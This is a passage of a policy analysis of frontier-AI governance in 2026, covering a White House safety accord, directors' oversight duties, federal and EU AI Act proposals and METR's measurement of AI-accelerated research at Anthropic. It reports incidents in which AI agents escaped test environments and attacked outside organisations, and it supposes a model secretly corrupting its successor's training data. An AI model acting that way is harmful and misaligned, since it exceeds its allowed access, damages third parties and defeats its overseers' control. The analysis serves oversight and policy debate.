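The federal government took up independent audits in September 2026 but did not make them compulsory. On September 29, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the president's preferred term for AI in general. The signatories were the chief executives of Anthropic (Dario Amodei), Google (Sundar Pichai), Nvidia (Jensen Huang) and Meta (Mark Zuckerberg), along with Elon Musk for xAI and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) links the accord's wording to recent incidents at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI in which models had reached beyond their test environments.

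webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives most of the text. Each company commits to four layers of control:

- Internal controls monitor what the models can do and whether they are aligned, "during training and deployment", in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They must also ensure that models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
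- An internal team makes sure that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work as intended.
- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and ensures that the company deals with what they find.

The accord therefore covers development as well as deployment, at least on paper, whereas the June executive order concerns access to models before release. The second layer might have helped OpenAI in July, because a team assigned to check the monitors could have noticed that they were not running on the tests that led to the attack.

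However, the text mentions neither AI research automation nor self-improvement. It sets no deadlines and doesn't specify when a company must stop a training run. The outside auditor assesses whether the controls operate as intended, which leaves open whether those controls are adequate. The auditor's findings go to the board, and the accord includes no commitment to publish them or send them to the government.

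The accord also has no means of enforcement. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and according to the text, it may make sense to turn the commitments into law over time.

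California's SB 53 may make the accord's promises slightly more enforceable. It prohibits materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. A company that falsely told the public it had completed the accord's audits could therefore face a penalty, although a company that said nothing about them would not face one.

### Directors' duty of oversight

The accord's board committee may also matter because, under the Delaware law that governs most large American AI developers, directors can be personally liable for failing to oversee their company. Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* argues that this duty already covers self-improving systems.

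Directors' duty of oversight comes from a 1996 case called *Caremark*, and *Stone v. Ritter* gave it its present form in 2006. Shareholders can bring a claim if directors utterly failed to set up a system for reporting serious risks to the board, or had one and consciously ignored its warnings. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), which followed a deadly listeria outbreak at an ice cream maker, made clear that this system must cover risks central to the business. A 2023 case involving McDonald's extended the duty to officers within their own areas, so it could apply to a technology chief who designed a self-improving system.

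Directors would not need to understand the technology, but they would need to make sure that managers kept track of it and reported to them. The Stanford post gives examples of choices that would make a system impossible to oversee, such as switching off tamper-proof logs to improve performance or letting a model deploy its own code changes without human approval. A board that heard about such choices and did nothing would be in the most danger.

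SB 53 strengthens the argument because it makes internal-use risk a matter of legal compliance for the developers it covers, and breaking a statute is more serious than misjudging a business risk. Delaware courts have been reluctant to hold directors liable for ordinary business risks. They dismissed a claim against the directors of SolarWinds, whose software hackers had used to get into the networks of thousands of customers, because the shareholders had not alleged specific facts showing bad faith. The accord could also strengthen the argument, because if companies set up the committees they promised, directors will receive written warnings and will find it harder to say later that they did not know.

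But no court has yet applied the duty to self-improving AI, and shareholders must show bad faith, not just negligence. Failing to file a report that SB 53 requires would not by itself prove bad faith. These suits also come after the harm, and any money recovered normally goes to the company, not to outsiders such as Hugging Face.

The Stanford post defines recursive self-improvement as lasting changes by a system to the way it improves, which compound over time with little human control. It says that companies are already building and deploying such systems, but Anthropic and OpenAI describe a less automated process in which people still choose the directions and judge the results. The duty probably also applies to serious risks from partial automation, but the argument is strongest for a kind of system that no frontier developer says it has. For now, the argument is mainly useful in practice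 because it gives a company's lawyers a reason to tell the board what records to ask for.

### Proposals for a federal law

The main proposals in Congress and from industry differ in how much of a developer's internal work they would cover. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. It includes incident reporting and implies funding of about $100 million a year for CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, according to *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, addresses the development loop more directly. It recommends that Congress require transparency about how developers manage the risks of automated AI research, and that it give CAISI at least $84 million a year.

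OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which shares its title with Khan's analysis, is the most detailed plan for examining what happens inside AI developers. It proposes that large developers pay for an independent audit each year and that organisations certified by CAISI carry out periodic technical assessments. Early priorities for the assessments would include progress towards recursive self-improvement, "highly capable internal deployments" and internal monitoring. OpenAI's stated reason is that tests tied to deployment may not show governments how capabilities are developing between releases.

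The blueprint would also make CAISI's pre-release tests compulsory for the most capable models. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead without penalty. Khan points out that this would make the requirement weakest when CAISI was most overloaded. Eight days later, Anthropic proposed a stricter system in which the government could block or reverse a deployment. That power still concerns deployment, although Amodei's outline for legislation in November would also cover the use of models to build their successors.

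Khan's main objection to OpenAI's plan is that it could free developers from state laws such as SB 53 before the federal system works. There is no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement and no real pool of qualified auditors, and both would take years to develop. Yet the blueprint also asks Congress to override state laws on the same risks, which Congress could do in a single vote. OpenAI does say that the override should come with the comprehensive federal framework "in place", but Congress could enact that framework long before the methods and auditors it relies on exist.

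Khan also worries about who will shape the measurements. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop them with the developers, using data the developers supply. Khan accepts that the government needs their expertise, but wants it to keep the final say, publish the methods and have outsiders validate them. She questions the need for private auditors. The government uses them elsewhere because it has too many assessments to do itself, whereas there are only about five frontier developers. Government assessors would not depend on the companies for their fees, and might be quicker to set up. Her argument challenges Ball's preference for private bodies, but its strength depends largely on whether CAISI could hire enough experts. Khan expects the cost of competing with industry salaries to be a bigger constraint than computing power.

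Overriding state law could also narrow incident reporting. OpenAI's blueprint would have companies report critical incidents "involving deployed models". SB 53 has no such limit, and its reporting form includes a question about internal use. The research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face was never deployed. If Congress adopted OpenAI's wording and overrode the state laws, companies might not have to report a more serious attack by a similar model.

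## The EU AI Act and the dispute over its research exemption

The European Union's AI Act gives regulators more power over AI developers than California's or New York's law does, but it has no express rule on whether it covers a model that a developer uses only internally. The Act grew out of EU product-safety law, so most duties begin when a company puts something on the market, and it excludes much of the research done before then. In autumn 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, began to test how far that exclusion goes, after agents at OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into outside organisations during tests.

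### When the Act applies to a model

The Act treats AI models and AI systems differently. A model becomes part of a system once a developer puts it in a scaffold. The Act covers a system once the provider sells it or "puts it into service", which includes supplying it for the provider's own use in the Union, according to *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memo from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. For a general-purpose model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, the Act mentions only placing the model on the market.

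Placing a model on the market means making it available in the Union for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists downloads, cloud services and apps as examples. It also counts use in internal processes that are essential to a product or service the company provides to others, or that affect people's rights in the Union.

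The Act places its heaviest duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model carries this risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Providers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce the risks, secure the models and report serious incidents.

Three provisions exclude research:

- Article 2(6) excludes models and systems that someone has "specifically developed and put into service" solely for scientific research and development.
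- Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development activity on a model or system before the provider places it on the market or puts it into service.
- Article 3(63), which defines a general-purpose model, leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

The exclusion in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the research must still comply with other EU law, according to the copy of the Act published by DATUREX, a German data-protection firm. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny*, an article on the site HealthManagement.org, describes real-world testing as temporary trials outside the laboratory, with human participants and official approval. Even for planned trials, it is unclear exactly what counts. A hospital might let a system collect live data without showing anyone its output. This could count as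 real-world testing if the aim is to test the system for its intended purpose, but purely technical checks might not.

Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, addresses purely internal use most directly. In the copies published by Mishcon de Reya, a law firm, and the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group concerned with AI risk, it makes four points that are hard to reconcile. A model counts as on the market if its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. The duties don't apply to purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. The duties should "always" apply to models with systemic risk. But the definition of a general-purpose model should not cover models used before release solely for research, development and prototyping.

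The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) takes "always" to mean that purely internal use does not exempt a model with systemic risk. But if a model used only for research isn't a general-purpose model under the Act, it can't be a general-purpose model with systemic risk either. Courts may use a recital to interpret an article but not to override it, so the definition in Article 3(63) carries more weight.

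### Research on a model and research by a model

Pistillo weighs both sides and concludes that the Act arguably covers most internal use. When a developer gives its staff in the EU an agent to work with, it puts a system into service for its own use. Under recital 97, the model inside that system counts as being on the market, even if no customer gets access.

In his view, the research exclusions would not change this, because Article 2(8) exempts work done on a model before it is put into service, but not work the model does afterwards. A model that writes training code for its successor is already in service, even though the successor is still in development.

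Article 2(6) concerns models that do research, but Pistillo thinks it is narrow, because a general-purpose model that also helps the legal department was not developed for the "sole purpose" of science. Recital 25 also distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research, without defining either. Pistillo borrows a test from the EU's chemicals law, which treats research as scientific if it happens under controlled conditions and uses less than one tonne of a substance a year, and treats scaling up production in a pilot plant as product-oriented. By analogy, training a small model to misbehave so that researchers can study it would be scientific, while finding ways to use chips more efficiently would be product-oriented.

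He admits that the analogy is shaky. The Large Hadron Collider is enormous and clearly scientific, so a project's size is a poor guide to whether it counts as scientific research. Its purpose is not a much better guide, since a general discovery about how models learn may be used in a product within a year. Under the EU's data protection law, scientific research is a broader category that includes technological development and privately funded work.

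The main argument also has problems. Pistillo himself doubts that "placing on the market" naturally describes giving a tool to one's own staff. Legislators included "putting into service" for systems but not for models, perhaps deliberately. The European Commission tells the public that research and development before a system or model is "released on the market" falls outside the Act, which suggests that the exclusion lasts until release, even if staff are already using the model.

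Location is another difficulty, because the leading developers do most of their research in the United States. The Act also covers a system outside the EU if people use its output in the EU, and Pistillo suggests that this could include a developer sending an agent's research results to staff in a European office. A developer could try to avoid this by keeping the work and its results outside the EU. But if it later sold a model in the EU that was built from those results, a regulator might argue that the output was being used there after all.

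### What the Code of Practice adds

The Code of Practice for general-purpose models is a set of voluntary commitments that providers can use to show they comply with the Act. Its Safety and Security chapter applies to models with systemic risk and covers development in much more detail than the Act does. Signatories agree to assess and reduce risk along "the entire model lifecycle", including before a model reaches the market. They also agree to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable.

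The chapter lists the ability to automate AI research and development as a source of systemic risk. Signatories must also give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, a Model Report on each model they bring to market. Among other things, the report must describe how the model has helped develop, oversee or evaluate other models, and how the company plans to develop the model further over the next six months, including with the help of other AI.

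Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the whole Code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act and show their compliance another way.

However, the Code cannot extend the Act. It explains how to meet the Act's duties, so a signatory can argue that a model outside the Act is also outside the Code. The words "entire lifecycle" are easiest to apply to a model that the company eventually sells. Shortly before the enforcement powers began, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, likewise said in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity* that providers must evaluate advanced models before placing them on the EU market. A company that plans to sell a model therefore has good reason to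 manage its risks early, but one that plans to keep it in-house can dispute whether it has any duty.

### An in-house model that trains its successor

Suppose a developer trains a model with more than 10^25 operations and never sells it. The model writes code, produces training data and grades results for a successor, which the developer also keeps to itself.

Article 2(8) excludes the training of the in-house model from the Act. Under Pistillo's argument, the Act would apply once the model starts work on its successor, provided that staff in the EU use the model or its output. The developer would reply that a model used only for research and development doesn't meet the definition of a general-purpose model. The developer probably has the better argument, because it relies on an article, while Pistillo's relies heavily on a recital. The developer's position would be weaker if staff also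 used the model for ordinary office work, because research would no longer be the model's sole purpose.

If the Code applied, a signatory would have to test whether the model could automate AI research, and stop using it if the risks were unacceptable. But neither model would reach the market, so the AI Office would receive no Model Report and would have to trust the company's judgement.

If the developer sells the successor in Europe, the Act clearly applies to the successor, and the AI Office gets a report that may include how the in-house model helped build it. The case for covering the in-house model also becomes much stronger, because its work is now arguably an internal process essential to a product the company sells. But like other checks tied to release, the report would arrive only after the in-house model had finished its work on the successor.

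In another variation, the developer sells neither model, but the in-house model breaks into another company's servers during a test. Article 2(8) excludes testing unless it takes place in real-world conditions. The attack had real-world effects, but the rules for real-world testing are written for planned trials, and nobody planned one here. A regulator could argue that the exclusion covers only testing that stays inside the test environment. The developer could answer that an accident doesn't turn an experiment into a product. Other laws, such as those on computer crime, apply in either case.

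### The Commission questions OpenAI and Anthropic

Lawyers were discussing these gaps well before any agent escaped. In April 2025, *Applicability of EU’s AI rulebook raises string of thorny questions* (Bertuzzi, 2025) listed the Act's effect on the development phase among the open problems. The problem became a practical one in summer 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and an Anthropic model got into three outside organisations.

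On October 9, the Commission called a special meeting of the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts who advise on enforcing the Act. The European Commission's *AI scientific panel* page lists the topics as loss of control, how well people can monitor models, and recursive self-improvement. Virkkunen told the panel that the AI Office had sent its first requests for information to providers of the most advanced models. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the requests covered security, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of. They also covered outside evaluation and monitoring of how models are used.

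Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) then reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Both had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report. The AI Office asked the companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, not only the two known incidents, and also asked whether any had affected the EU and what the companies had changed as a result, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, from November 25. Answers to the first question could be valuable even without a penalty, since the panel's experts had warned that many incidents may go unreported.

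Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He called it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent as put into service because it escaped from a test, and said legislators had never foreseen the problem. An unnamed Commission official partly agreed, saying "We won't enforce in the testing phase." But the official argued that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and then affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face, which operates worldwide. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

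The comparison explains why the Commission wants to act, but it doesn't supply a legal basis. The Act applies to models that a provider has placed on the market, which may not cover a model that affects the market from outside. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that, according to people familiar with the matter, the incidents could instead count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This fits the Code's lifecycle approach, but it works best for a model that the company sells.

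The Commission may have a simpler route, because a small part of the agents' activity in the attack came from GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI sells. If that model was already on the EU market in July, Article 2(8) would not exempt OpenAI's tests of it, because the exclusion covers only activity before a model is placed on the market. The Commission could then examine whether OpenAI had properly managed the risks of a model that the Act undoubtedly covers, without deciding how the Act applies to models that never leave the company.

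### Possible investigations and penalties

Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or delay until January. As of December 6, the Commission had not announced any. According to Stanciuc, a spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

The Commission has had full enforcement powers over general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. It can demand information and access to a model, carry out its own evaluation and restrict a model's sale. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* outlines the procedure, which took effect on August 10. The procedure covers how access is provided, how independent experts are chosen, and a company's right to see the file and respond to preliminary findings before the Commission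 imposes a fine. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*). For a company with $20 billion in turnover, that would be $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation under California's SB 53.

The dates may also cause a dispute. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the attack on Hugging Face happened about three weeks before the Commission gained the power to enforce them. OpenAI could argue that the Commission should not fine it for what it did before then. That argument would not apply to any failure to properly answer the questions asked in the autumn.

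### Should research be exempt?

The Act's stated reason for the exemption is respect for freedom of science. Recital 25 pairs this with a duty on researchers to follow recognised ethical and professional standards, according to the text published by the Future of Life Institute. There are also practical reasons. A developer may train hundreds of small trial models and discard nearly all of them, and a university group has no compliance department to document each one. An experiment that stays on the researchers' own computers also exposes no one outside to harm.

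The point about small laboratories holds for most AI but is weak for the models at issue here, because few universities or start-ups can afford to train a model with 10^25 operations. Legislators could require risk management for internal use of models above that threshold and exempt everyone else. Safety researchers who deliberately train small, badly behaved models would stay below the threshold, and Article 2(6) would probably protect them anyway.

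The public avoids exposure only if containment holds, and it failed at both companies. The chemicals law could be a model for a compromise, since it gives researchers more freedom because they work with small amounts in controlled conditions. An AI exemption could similarly require developers to show that their test environments are secure. This would cost more than the blanket exemption, and regulators would need the skill to judge the evidence. But developers would keep most of their freedom to choose research questions, because the condition would restrict how they run dangerous experiments and not what they may study.

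Freedom of research is the hardest objection to answer, because frontier developers make scientific discoveries and often can't tell in advance which ones will improve a product. An official who could stop a training run might also delay useful work on safety. These concerns are a good argument against requiring approval for each experiment, but a much weaker one against requiring companies to assess the risks of a powerful model before they give it access to their code and computing clusters.

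The Commission's position would leave most of the development loop uncovered. If the Act becomes enforceable only when a model escapes and affects the market, regulators can act only after an accident. A model that quietly put faults into its successor's training data without leaving the company's network would not trigger enforcement. The prospect of a large fine gives developers a reason to contain their agents better, but little reason to check what those agents are building.

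Liability law has a similar limit, because someone must first suffer harm and trace it to the developer. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discussed renewed calls for EU rules on who pays when AI causes harm, including during testing. The Commission had earlier withdrawn its proposal for an AI Liability Directive. New rules could help a victim like Hugging Face without settling what the AI Act covers.

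Even a clear legal duty would need people to enforce it. Before the powers took effect, about 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández (2026, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Virkkunen expects the EU's expanded capacity for evaluating models to be ready only by 2027. The current staff may be enough to question a few companies about known incidents, but regular checks on internal use at every frontier developer would require far more staff, or outside evaluators who already work inside the companies.

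## METR's measurement of how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic

From August to October 2026, a small team from METR worked inside Anthropic to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's model development. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025, and that AI probably accounted for most of the increase. The result matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of the pace of progress as a threshold. The result is hard to check because Anthropic removed most of the best evidence from the published version.

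### What counts as a doubling

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promises safeguards that depend on what its models can do. It has revised the policy repeatedly since September 2023, and several of the revisions concern AI research (Anthropic, 2026). In March 2025 it split its research threshold into two levels, one for a model that could fully automate entry-level research work and one for a model that could dramatically accelerate progress. When it rewrote the policy in February 2026, it described this acceleration as AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers noticed that this could mean doubling the pace at which models improve, or only doubling what each researcher gets done. In April Anthropic confirmed that it meant the pace of model improvement, which is much harder to double because it also depends on computing power.

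Another revision took effect in July. The threshold now has two conditions, according to Cotra (2026) in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Anthropic must observe or expect overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as they did in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to AI research. It must also be plausible that the automation of research, rather than faster growth in computing power or some other input, is the cause. Anthropic can therefore cross the threshold based on a forecast, before it has measured a doubling. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study and did not see the unredacted report.

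The choice of baseline makes a large difference. The research group Epoch AI found that the industry's best models gained about 8 points a year on its capability index before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. The change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The industry had therefore nearly doubled its pace before AI was doing much of the research. If the baseline is 15 points a year, as the July wording suggests, a developer needs about 30 to qualify. This threshold is harder to reach, but reaching it would show a speed-up beyond the one that had already happened. Epoch's figures from before 2023 are very uncertain, so the estimate of 8 points a year is only rough.

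According to the page on the policy, in early February 2026, before the rewrite, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" if a model crossed the lower research threshold. The case had to identify the most pressing risks of misalignment and explain how the company had reduced them. Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 was below that threshold, but admitted that this was becoming difficult to establish and depended on more subjective judgement than it liked. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway. The April update adds that Anthropic may pause development whenever it thinks this appropriate, even if the policy doesn't require it.

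OpenAI and Google DeepMind define their thresholds differently. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) rates a model "High" for self-improvement if its benefit, compared with 2024, is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. A model is "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research. One sign of this would be a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) has one level for models that have substantially accelerated AI progress and another for models that can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at a comparable cost. A doubling would cross Anthropic's threshold but fall far short of OpenAI's factor of five. Google DeepMind would have to judge whether a doubling qualifies for its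 first level, because the framework doesn't put a number on "substantially". OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would rewrite its safety rules, so its definitions may change.

### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR called the access unprecedented. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which METR lists measurements from both main phases of training, scores for internal models, Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, and forecasts for a future model.

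Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR still could not freely explore Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models. The team therefore depended largely on what Anthropic had already measured. Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and improving capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion.

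METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. One member of the team had been discussing a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work.

Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a true figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The judgement covers only "well-specified" tasks, which have a clear goal and an answer that someone can check. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) omitted this qualification, summarising the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year ago.

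### How two slopes produce a factor of two

The main published evidence comes from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score for each model. No single test would work for this purpose, because a test that was hard in 2024 may be trivial in 2026. The index gets around this with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the tests together. In its usual form:

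expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the test, and a determines how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. Two models that never took the same test can be compared if other models link their tests. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of tests, most of them internal, according to the notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Few results connect these tests to Epoch's public data, so Anthropic's scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones.

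To look for acceleration, analysts plot the scores against time and fit two straight lines that meet at a chosen date. The acceleration factor is the slope of the second line divided by the slope of the first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anthropic's best score rose 24 points in the 19 months from March 2024 to October 2025 and 29 points in the following 12 months. The first slope is 24 × 12 / 19, or about 15 points a year, and the second is 29 points a year. The acceleration factor is then 29 / 15, or about 1.9, which means the company would have made almost two years of progress at its earlier rate in one year.

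The factor is sensitive to errors near the point where the lines meet. If Anthropic had underestimated its October 2025 models by 4 points, the first period's gain would be 28 points, or almost 18 a year, and the second period's gain would be only 25 a year. The factor would drop to 1.4, even though the scores at both ends stayed the same.

METR's actual results vary by about as much:

| Analysis | Acceleration factor |
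| --- | --- |
| Anthropic's models, including recent internal ones | 1.9 (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's earlier estimate, without the newest internal models | about 1.7 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Lowest and highest results under METR's alternative choices | 1.1 and 2.9 |

The newer internal models strengthen the case that the trend has changed, though outsiders cannot test them. Mowshowitz notes that with only the public models, one could argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump and that progress otherwise continued at its old pace.

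METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic may have understated its earlier scores, which would make 1.9 too high. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case the combined figure could be misleading. Both figures could also be roughly right, because a company catching up with its rivals improves faster than the industry as a whole.

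The index is also less reliable for very capable models. When a model's capability is far above a test's difficulty, its score is close to 100% and barely rises as the model improves. METR notes that Anthropic's tests are increasingly "saturated" in this way, so the newest models, which matter most for the second slope, may be the hardest to place on the index.

Progress can double in speed on this index without doubling in speed on other measures. Epoch found that the industry's progress on its index nearly doubled in speed in 2024, while growth in the length of tasks that models could complete in METR's tests sped up by only 40%. If a threshold specifies a factor of two but not a measure, people could easily disagree about whether it has been crossed.

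### Was AI the cause?

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but calls this substantially uncertain. On the simplest reading, if the pace is 1.9 times the old one, AI contributed about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. Whether that satisfies Anthropic's second condition depends on whether AI must account for the whole doubling or only most of it. METR also thinks other factors probably influenced the initial speed-up in late 2025.

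METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change in pace. Computing power is the most obvious alternative explanation because developers train on more of it every year, but steady growth would help explain the old pace, not why it changed. A smaller gap in the evidence remains because Anthropic dropped a check. A company could also speed up progress by moving computing power from safety research to improving capabilities, even if the total grew no faster.

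New staff could have a similar effect, but Cotra assumes that Anthropic's human workforce has kept growing at about its old rate, so hiring would not explain the change either. Benchmark tuning is harder to rule out. If Anthropic began training its models on tasks that resembled its own tests, the scores would rise faster than general ability, and data on staff or computing power would not reveal this.

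The choice of baseline could also bias the estimate in either direction. METR says Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the acceleration. But Anthropic launched its coding agent in February 2025, so AI was already helping with some of the work in the last eight months of the baseline. A baseline entirely without such help might give a higher factor.

Cotra works backwards from the result to ask how much AI must be helping each researcher. In her model, capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, so the growth rates of the two add up. If both contributed equally to the old pace and compute keeps growing as before, then algorithmic progress has to triple for the total to double:

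(3 + 1) / (1 + 1) = 2

Better algorithms in turn require researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that these matter about equally, so algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour, and tripling progress would take 9 times as much labour. The requirement grows over time because researchers find the easiest improvements first, so she estimates that it would take about 10 times as much labour, with wide uncertainty.

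Anthropic's clarification in April mattered because, under the same model, AI could double the productivity of a company's researchers and still leave the company far below the threshold. With that doubling, algorithmic progress would be about 1.4 times as fast, and overall capabilities progress only about 1.2 times as fast.

A tenfold gain is a strong claim, which Cotra describes as every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside. She finds some support in informal reports from Anthropic staff, who put their gain from internal models at about twelvefold. But such reports are weak evidence. In *METR's latest AI survey says developers feel faster, but value is murkier* (2026), 349 technical workers surveyed about the AI tools of early 2026 reported a median threefold gain in speed but only a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in the value of their work. Even the lower figures may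 be too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

Experiments, by contrast, can underestimate how much AI helps. In a later METR study of software developers, some tasks had to be done without AI. METR (2026) quotes a developer who avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours and that would otherwise take 20. Leaving out such tasks makes the measured benefit too small. This problem is likely to get worse, because fewer people will agree to work without AI as it becomes more useful.

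The METR researcher Kwa (2026) tried to avoid surveys by starting from Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day. Using standard economic models and assuming that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, he calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. Anthropic doubts that assumption, and others at METR disagree with his modelling. His result is a lower bound, so it is consistent with Cotra's tenfold figure but does little to confirm it. If researchers' true gain is closer to twofold than tenfold, either Cotra's model is badly wrong or something other than AI explains much of the acceleration.

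It is also unclear how well the index represents research. METR calls the link between well-specified tasks and broader ability uncertain. In its analysis of the 2024 acceleration, Epoch AI warned that tasks whose answers are hard to verify may not have sped up as much. Reinforcement learning works best where software can check the answer, so models may improve fastest on the tasks that go into the index, and more slowly at choosing a research question or noticing that an experiment was pointless.

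METR found in its interviews that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely on its own, though researchers described "signs of life". The acceleration therefore comes mostly from people working with AI. It is evidence of research automation, but not that recursive self-improvement has begun.

### Counting the work AI does

Developers also publish simpler measures of how much research AI does. Anthropic estimates that Claude leads 26% of its AI research and development, while OpenAI counted 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday in mid-August. Agents account for about three quarters of OpenAI's combined workdays, but that share isn't comparable to Anthropic's 26% because the two companies are counting different things.

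Anthropic's measure is the share of work that Claude leads, so it cannot exceed 100%. OpenAI counts workdays of effort, and a company could double that count by launching twice as many agents to attempt the same tasks, without learning anything more. Anthropic's measure is more relevant to oversight because it indicates how much people still decide. But the result depends on how Anthropic defines "leads" and how it weighs tasks against each other, since Claude could lead a quarter of all tasks without leading any of the most important ones.

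Extending such measures into the future is therefore risky. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's figures and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. His projection assumes the remaining tasks will be about as easy to automate as the first ones. Companies usually automate the easiest work first, and METR's finding about the most important parts of training suggests Anthropic has done the same.

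Both measures are more useful than the index for detecting that people are losing control of the work, but neither shows how fast models are improving, which is what Anthropic's threshold concerns. If the share of research led by AI rose quickly while the pace of progress stayed the same, people would be deciding much less, yet the threshold would not be crossed.

### From "not yet" to a crossed threshold

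Anthropic said in the public version of its August 2026 Risk Report that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". METR had access to a private version, which was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator pointed to a factor of 1.97, and thought it would have been more informative for Anthropic to describe this as roughly two.

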